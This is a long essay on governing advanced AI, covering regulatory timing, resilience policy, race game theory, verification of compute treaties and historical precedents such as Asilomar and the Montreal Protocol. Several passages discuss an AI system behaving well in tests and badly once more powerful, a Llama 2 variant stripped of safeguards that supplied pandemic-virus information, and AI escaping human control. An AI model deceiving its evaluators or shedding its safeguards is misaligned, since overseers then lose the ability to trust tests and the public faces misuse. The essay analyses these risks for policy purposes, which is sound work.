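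Countries are already settling norms for autonomous weapons and may make major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Elections and company appointments have deadlines too, because whoever holds power when AI becomes much more capable will have gained it earlier.

The test is sensible, but applying it requires predicting the order in which dangers and remedies will appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest reducing that problem by agreeing in advance on a clear trigger for stronger action, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning research. Without a trigger, officials might get used to each small advance and never take that action.

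### Safety that customers do not pay for

Taking the precautions in the calculation means losing ten years of benefits, and somebody has to be willing to accept that loss. Nielsen expects AI companies to supply the safety that their customers want, such as models that follow instructions and don't produce abuse. This safety makes the products more attractive, which helps to pay for more powerful systems. He doubts that companies will keep supplying safety that slows their growth, however sincere their staff are.

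Governments could tax dangerous AI systems to make developers pay for the risks they impose on others, but officials would have to price the danger. Nielsen compares this with estimating the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which the Obama administration put at roughly $50, the Trump administration at under $10 and the Biden administration at over $200. The danger from an AI system would be even harder to price, because it might come from abilities nobody had discovered yet.

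Treaties and laws have helped with several dangers that markets neglected, and Nielsen thinks people have responded better to threats they expected to be worse. In his view, agreement about superintelligence is particularly hard to reach because sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed account of how it could cause a catastrophe, but any route people can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find.

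Amodei would act before everyone agrees, but in stages. He wants to start with laws that make frontier developers disclose their safety practices, like those in California and New York, and add stronger rules as evidence of specific dangers accumulates. He thinks the time for targeted rules on biological weapons may be close. This approach works for dangers that come with some warning, but it could fail badly if the first clear evidence is a catastrophe. Amodei also believes that stopping AI isn't feasible, and he runs a frontier developer, so he has an obvious interest in rules that let development continue.

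### Why early plans are often wrong

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a problem for anyone who plans early, the dilemma of control. People can change a new technology fairly easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people know little at first because the technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build products from it and use them widely.

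Collingridge advised people to prefer choices they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, rather than rely on better prediction. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that he criticised the dilemma himself and proposed ways of keeping a technology controllable. His advice applies to how companies release AI. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

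The American political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps in his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. He argued that officials can't list every goal, compare every possible policy and predict all the results. In practice they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one they can agree on, and adjust it when they see what happens. People with different goals can often agree on a next step even when they could never agree on a complete plan. Small steps also make mistakes less damaging and easier to reverse.

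The mathematician John von Neumann made a similar recommendation in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes. He thought people could survive dangerous technologies only through "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Lindblom, by contrast, expected many steps to be wrong and relied on later ones to repair them. Von Neumann could not count on repairs, because his main concerns were nuclear weapons and control of the climate. Lindblom's method works for AI only if small decisions have small effects, and permitting one more model to be deployed might have large ones.

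Aaron Wildavsky, another American political scientist, contrasted anticipation with resilience in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Anticipation means predicting specific dangers and preventing them. Resilience means keeping the money, knowledge and flexibility to cope with dangers that nobody predicted. Wildavsky argued that a society can waste a great deal preventing harms that would never have happened, and become poorer and less able to handle the ones that do. He also thought that banning any trial that might go wrong would stop people from discovering how to make things safer. He accepted anticipation where people could predict a danger well and knew an effective remedy.

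### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating AI as normal technology combines many of these arguments. They want governments to rely mainly on resilience and to reject nonproliferation, or limits on who can obtain powerful AI. They doubt such limits would work for long, because knowledge of how to build AI is widespread and the cost of matching any given model keeps falling. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that AI has no physical bottleneck like the hard-to-get enriched uranium that nuclear weapons depend on. They estimate that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most.

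They also argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email might be an advertisement or part of a fraud, depending on what the user does with it. The best protection is therefore outside the model, in email filters, safer browsers and trained staff, which also work against human fraudsters.

They expect organisations to guard against misaligned AI by testing a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

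A system might instead behave well in tests and badly once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings. Amodei is less confident, because AI models behave differently in different circumstances, so a fault might not appear in testing or small-scale use. This is a serious weakness in the argument from gradual adoption, because testing a system on minor tasks protects people only if its behavior on them reliably predicts its behavior when more is at stake.

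*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, objects that AI could turn out to be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because defenders need to advance as fast as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis excludes military AI, including some of the cases where trial and error would be most dangerous.

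Resilience is also a plan, and governments may fail to carry it out. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check whether customers are asking for parts of a dangerous virus, and both Amodei and the Knight Institute essay support better screening. But Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States government has done little to build resilience, which requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies and is politically harder than restricting a few companies.

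### Five ways a plan can make things worse

Officials can set rules before they understand what they are regulating. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, as the Knight Institute essay recounts. Amodei reports that Anthropic had a similar problem with its voluntary safety rules, repeatedly drawing lines that seemed important in advance and later looked silly.

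Concentrating AI development in fewer organizations makes it easier to supervise, but also easier to abuse. Some people want to merge all the leading projects into one, so that developers no longer cut corners to get ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a merger could give a small group far too much power. It would also create a single point of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear the same vulnerability if most applications depend on one or two AI models.

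A plan to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, can start that race. Nielsen thinks the shared belief that AGI is coming does the most to speed up its development, because it attracts money and talented people. A national programme to build AGI first, of the kind Aschenbrenner urged, would strengthen that belief at home and give other countries a reason to hurry. Planning for safety could have a milder effect of the same kind if officials constantly described AI as the key to national power.

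A plan can also make people feel safer than they are. Nielsen describes an experiment in which Kevin Esvelt's research group told participants to ask an AI model, using openly malicious prompts, how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The original model, Llama 2, usually refused. A version altered to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information, though they might have found it by other means, perhaps more slowly. A regulator who had tested and approved only the original would have learned little about the danger of releasing its weights. Amodei uses the phrase "safety theater" for rules that take up time without making anyone safer.

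Finally, delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice. The notice period kept the process open to the public, but people were dying of COVID in the meantime. Restrictions on AI could similarly keep useful tools from defenders. Google has used language models to help find security flaws in open-source software. A rule against models that can find such flaws would hinder this work, while determined attackers could train their own.

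### Choosing between prevention and resilience

Anticipation and resilience conflict most clearly over who should have powerful AI. If the main danger is a system that escapes human control, it makes sense to have few powerful systems and watch them closely. If the main danger is people using AI against one another, it's safer to spread AI widely, so that defenders have it and nobody has a monopoly. Publishing a model's weights helps protect against misuse by spreading access, but may be disastrous if the model escapes control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can resolve this by compromise, since a policy halfway between restricting AI and spreading it could have the drawbacks of both.

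Many other policies help in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. They also recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models for now, while being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Promoting open models is the riskiest of these recommendations, because a government that later changes its policy can't take back the models already released.

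*Radical Optionality* argues for policies that keep options open across a broad range of scenarios, because AI's development is so uncertain. It warns that waiting has its own risks, even though uncertainty makes it tempting. A government that hires no experts and collects no information this year will have fewer choices next year. Keeping options open therefore requires some early spending, but not necessarily early restrictions.

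Prevention and resilience can also work in sequence. The Knight Institute essay accepts that testing models before release, if officials do it well, could give defenders more time to prepare. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software. Delaying its public release by six months would let hospitals and software companies use the model to find and fix those flaws before attackers could exploit them. The delay would achieve much less if they lacked the money or staff to make the repairs.

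The hardest dangers to manage are those that people can neither predict nor undo. Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation don't hold because nobody knows what to prevent, and resilience doesn't help when the harm is permanent. The best remaining approach is probably to limit how much can go wrong at once, by giving a new system little power at first, making it easy to withdraw, and extending its use only as evidence of safety accumulates. This takes time, so a developer who expects rivals to overtake it in the meantime has a reason to skip these precautions.

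## Models of coordination between rivals

The strength of that reason depends on what a developer gains by racing while its rivals hold back. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A developer that holds back while the other races gets 0. These illustrative numbers represent how much a developer values each outcome.

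### Two games that differ by one number

If a developer gets 5 by racing alone, it does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 4 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a developer that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing.

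If racing alone is worth 3, the developers are in an assurance game, where each one's best choice depends on what the rival does. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so restraint is better when p is more than one half. Two sensible developers could both hold back or both race, and in either case neither would gain by changing course alone.

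Verifying that each side keeps its word can reduce the harm to a developer that holds back alone, because it learns sooner that its rival is racing. If verification raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.8, restraint is worth 4p + 0.8(1 − p), and the threshold falls from one half to one sixth. A developer could then reasonably hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race.

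The same protection would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing still yields more than holding back, whether the rival holds back (5 against 4) or races (1 against 0.8). Verification has to reduce the payoff from cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability q, early enough for its rival to race too and leave both with 1. Racing secretly then yields 5 − 4q on average, which is less than 4 if q is more than one quarter. Even inspectors who miss most cheating could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, provided somebody acts on what they find.

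### Racing to the precipice

These games take the payoffs as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would give up to win. In its model, each team has a capability drawn at random from a range and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

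Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by 0.3 and has set its safety level at s. The second team could win by setting its own safety just below s − 0.3, which would be worth about s − 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). It gives up only if s is at most 0.3/e, so the leader chooses that level. With e at 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With e at 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

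The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because a team with many rivals probably won't win anyway and so has less to lose by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging teams and building trust between them. More teams can reduce the danger, however, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

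In the model, teams are safest when none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself, because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to cut safety. This result depends on each team making a single choice, with no chance to respond to the others, so it may not support secrecy when teams can respond.

### When rivals can watch and respond

After Amodei called on companies to pace the frontier, the economists Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) to study when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research and institutions, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk grows as the gap widens.

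If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep to a safe pace, and racing regardless of the circumstances is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in the assurance game. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth while they wait for safety to catch up.

In one version, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, firms cannot sustain pacing if the delay is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

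Information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learn only how close the race is. It can make the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond to a broken promise by racing themselves. Publishing capabilities could therefore help companies keep to limits they have agreed on, but without such an agreement it may simply alarm them. Even companies that have agreed on limits might still race, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium in the version with hidden models, however short the delay.

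### Pessimism that proves itself right

When both outcomes are possible, the firms' expectations strongly affect which one occurs. In the assurance game, two developers who each think the other is 60% likely to hold back will both hold back. If a persuasive report lowers both estimates to 40%, both will race, and each will take the other's conduct as proof that the report was right. Häggström argued in 2024 that pessimism about collective restraint can be self-fulfilling in this way.

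Pessimism about alignment has less of this effect, and stating it openly can even be useful. Häggström once wondered whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of alignment research, should have been more guarded about his pessimism, since it might discourage other researchers. He now thinks Yudkowsky was right to speak out, because false reassurance could lead a developer to release a system that only looked safe in the laboratory. People who doubt that alignment will succeed also have more reason to seek an agreement.

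Limited experimental evidence suggests that people respond more to their rivals than to the danger itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player forward one step per round and unsafe development one and a half, but unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

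Players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

### Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty

Häggström's argument doesn't apply to a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever a developer believes about its rival. Aschenbrenner defends racing largely by arguing that the United States and China are in one. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 report, he compares superintelligence with the technology that won the Gulf War. With a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, the American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours on the ground, losing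 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough.

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that took AI seriously enough to be afraid of it would also see what they could gain by winning the race to develop it. He also distinguishes stable from unstable arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of weapons, so neither could dominate the other by secretly building a few more. If both had disarmed completely, a few secret weapons would have been decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI agreement would resemble complete disarmament, because a secret crash programme could put a country that cheated permanently ahead.

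This is a serious argument, and goodwill isn't enough to answer it. If the payoff for racing while the rival holds back were 40 instead of 5, inspectors would have to catch more than 92% of cheating, up from 25%, to make restraint worthwhile.

Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment is also relevant to his pessimism about a treaty. Suppose racing alone is worth 6 if the AI works as intended and 0 if it causes a disaster, and the other payoffs stay the same. A government that puts the chance of disaster at one in six values racing alone at 5 and is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts the chance at one half values it at 3 and is in an assurance game. Strong evidence that alignment is difficult could therefore make a treaty easier to reach, if both governments believed it.

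Aschenbrenner would seek an agreement later. He wants democracies to gain a lead of about two years, so that they could pause for six months if a safety problem required it. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on the technology. He cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as the precedent.

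The plan depends on China waiting for that offer. Aschenbrenner himself expects that countries will be strongly tempted to attack a rival's computers before it pulls ahead. China would also have little reason to trust a promise that nobody could enforce after an American victory. He also warns that poor security at American companies would let China steal their algorithms, in which case racing faster might not produce a lead.

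Critics of Aschenbrenner's report think it could help cause the race it predicts. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his account "performative" because describing AI as a matter of national survival encourages governments to treat it that way. Häggström, who doubts that China is bound to race, notes that the Communist Party already worries about the power of the country's technology companies and might not want an AI that could compete with Xi Jinping. A reader replied that the party might want one that locked in Xi's goals.

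Other sceptics expect China to sign an agreement and break it. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that American companies would obey a treaty because the courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. It cites the conduct of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and of the Soviet Union under nuclear agreements. This risk is a good reason not to rely on promises or each country's own courts, and it makes independent verification more important.

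### Whether anyone could check

Most research on verification concerns computing power, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) examines how inspectors could find those chips, check that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirm that a model's test results are genuine. It uses the amount of computing as a stand-in for danger because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write better limits, so a country could obey such a limit and still build something dangerous.

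*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how countries use thousands of AI chips. Brundage, the conditional optimist from the Brussels workshop, is a co-author. Three are technical methods: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. With sensors, for example, inspectors could rerun part of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust, then check whether the declared work accounts for all the power the data centre consumed. The other three methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work.

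The methods that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose staff are loyal or frightened. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

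Known data centres are easier to check than secret ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes gathering evidence from the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world. That would help inspectors check what a declared site was doing, but it wouldn't help them find a secret one.

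Finding secret sites is the weakest point, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. The cooling for 1,000 looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit in a shipping container. If a country deliberately hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

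How much this matters depends on the limit inspectors enforce. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above totals ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If each H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a secret site with 10,000 of them could break the strictest limit in about three days but would need almost eight years to break the loosest. A site with 100,000 could break the loosest in less than ten months. Better algorithms will make these searches harder, because developers will need less computing for the same capability and governments will have to lower the limits.

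New chips are much easier to track, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. The main problem is chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and expect that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Governments could start keeping records of new chips before they agree on any limits, so that they have fewer chips to find later.

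Some hiding places may prove impractical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an underwater option that other researchers had proposed, and notes that nobody has established whether such sites could be large enough to train frontier models. Finding a violation also helps only if the other parties respond, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze whether they would.

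### What the models leave out

Two-player games make restraint look easier than it would be with many developers. Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if every rival holds back, and the threshold probability is still one half. A developer with one rival that is 90% likely to hold back should also hold back. With ten such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 35%, so the developer should race. This calculation overstates the difficulty if some rivals are too far behind to matter. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends Fernández Domingos and Han's race to more than two companies, but most of the models in this section have only two.

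Governments are divided internally. Baker and colleagues report that American technology lobbyists appear to have turned Congress against regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give China the lead. Chinese officials also retreated from stricter proposals, amid discussion that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Opponents of restraint in each country could cite the other's progress. A president who wanted a treaty might not get it ratified, and a successor could withdraw from it.

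Companies may also want shared rules to shut out competitors, as Andreessen warned. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't test this, because it has no newcomers and development costs nothing. In the model, both firms earn more when they advance together, so avoiding disaster is their only reason to slow down. Real companies might also welcome a slower race because it would save them money or keep smaller competitors from catching up.

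Limiting the rules to very large training runs, as Baker and colleagues propose, would exempt most newcomers at first. But if governments have to lower the limit because algorithms improve, the rules will also cover smaller developers, who will find compliance harder to afford than established companies will.

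## What earlier technologies show about foresight

Governments and scientists have faced the pressures in these models before. Five documented cases are useful for comparison: gene splicing, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, nuclear weapons, the year-2000 computer fault and pandemics. In each case, somebody gave a warning in time to prevent at least some of the harm. The cases differ in how long it took to establish a binding rule and how confident we can be that the precautions mattered.

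### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg dropped that part of the work. By 1973 a simpler technique had made such experiments possible in many laboratories. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. David Baltimore (2022), in *Session I Keynote Baltimore*, recalls that the Academy was slow to respond, so Berg put together a committee himself.

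In a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Some scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

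The pause gave scientists time to organise a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists argued for days about risks that nobody could measure. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) credits the lawyers with ending the stalemate by explaining that scientists could be personally liable for an accident.

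In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind airlocks and shower on leaving. The statement also called for weakened bacteria that could not survive outdoors, and advised against a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Berg and colleagues described the risk ratings as interim and expected scientists to revise them in either direction, which is close to what Collingridge later recommended.

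The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Companies followed them voluntarily. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended experiments for three months, had a board of residents hear more than 100 hours of testimony, and then wrote the guidelines into local law. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but none passed. The NIH relaxed its rules as experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

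Without the pause, probably nothing terrible would have happened. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, judges that the feared dangers were close to non-existent, though she found no strong argument for safety that the scientists should have noticed at the time. She also asks whether their precautions would have worked against a real danger. The weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers believed. If organisms escaped once a month and better procedures halved that rate, the precautions would prevent half the illness from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would delay the harm by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation.

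Asilomar shows that a small profession can pause briefly and then follow rules. It is weaker evidence that people can plan far ahead, because the participants, as Baltimore told Grace, spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Grace also doubts that they would have shut down a large area of research over a moderate, unproven risk, since many wanted to resume work and avoid regulation.

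The organisers of the Asilomar meeting left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. In *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Cernea Clark (2025) reports the historian Luis Campos's view that the meeting is remembered in conflicting ways, as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist attempt to escape oversight. *Taking responsibility*, an essay on Asilomar's legacy, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. These views can all be partly true, since the scientists took the risk of accidents seriously, the accidents proved unlikely, and the scientists kept control of a decision that affected many people who were not at the meeting.

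### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet rays. Manufacturers had been making CFCs since about 1930.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. In 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the same year. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required all countries to stop.

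Two of the treaty's provisions encouraged countries to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose customers, and from 1990 rich members paid poorer ones to switch away from CFCs. In assurance-game terms, the treaty reduced both the gain from holding out and the cost of cooperating. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed early regulation but came to support international limits in 1986, expecting to be able to sell substitutes.

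Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026), citing figures from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances. The chemicals already in the air take decades to disappear. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the last full scientific assessment, from 2022, which projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports newer research suggesting that space debris and leaks of chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to ten years.

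The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor test of the treaty, since 2025 and 2026 would lead to opposite conclusions. At its worst point in 2025, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica.

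A better test is to estimate how large the hole would have been in the same weather with more chemicals in the air. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, does this in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak, and he thinks it could have been one or two million larger if the chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level. In 2009 Newman and his colleagues modelled a world that never regulated CFCs, with production growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. The growth rate is an assumption, and some countries would surely have regulated CFCs on their own. But the chemistry is well understood, so this is the most reliable estimate of a disaster avoided in any of the five cases.

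### Nuclear weapons

According to the research group AI Impacts, the physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction and foresaw its use in explosives by 1934, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British War Office to keep the patent secret. In 1939 a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. Time's *Doomsday* calls this the last such attempt at self-policing before the recombinant DNA pause. Szilárd's excellent foresight then contributed to an arms race, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first and helped to start the American bomb project.

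The Franck Report, written by physicists in Chicago including Szilárd, warned the American government in June 1945 that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would make an arms race hard to prevent. A year later Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity and inspect all countries. No government could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. Each government was asking the other to take the greater risk first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin's bomb programme was already under way when the plan was presented, and historians disagree about whether he would have accepted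 any plan.

Governments had more success with narrower agreements. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The ban greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers later carried out more tests underground than they had above ground.

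The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty deserves some of the credit, but so do American security guarantees, pressure from both superpowers and the cost of a bomb, and nobody can determine how much each contributed.

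The treaties didn't remove the danger from the weapons that remained. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Some people think these events show that human safeguards work, and others think they show that we were lucky. We can't tell which view is right from the 80 years without a nuclear war, because even if the chance of war were 1% every year, there would be about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one.

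### The year-2000 fault

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about this in print in 1971. Few organisations acted for two decades, because managers would have paid for repairs that mainly benefited their successors. Companies began serious work in the mid-1990s, and in February 1998 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to make sure their critical programmes kept running. The Commerce Department estimated the American cost of the repairs at about $100 billion.

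Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The United States Senate's special committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending on repairs had been unnecessary, because countries and small firms that did little also had few problems. Defenders of the spending replied that many of those countries had fewer old systems and benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. Some repairs were clearly necessary, but many organisations could probably have fixed minor systems only after they failed.

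The fault was unusually easy to manage once people paid attention. Everyone knew the deadline, an engineer could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward, and a company that fixed its own systems got most of the benefit.

### Pandemic preparedness

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was 40 out of 100, and the report warned that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54.

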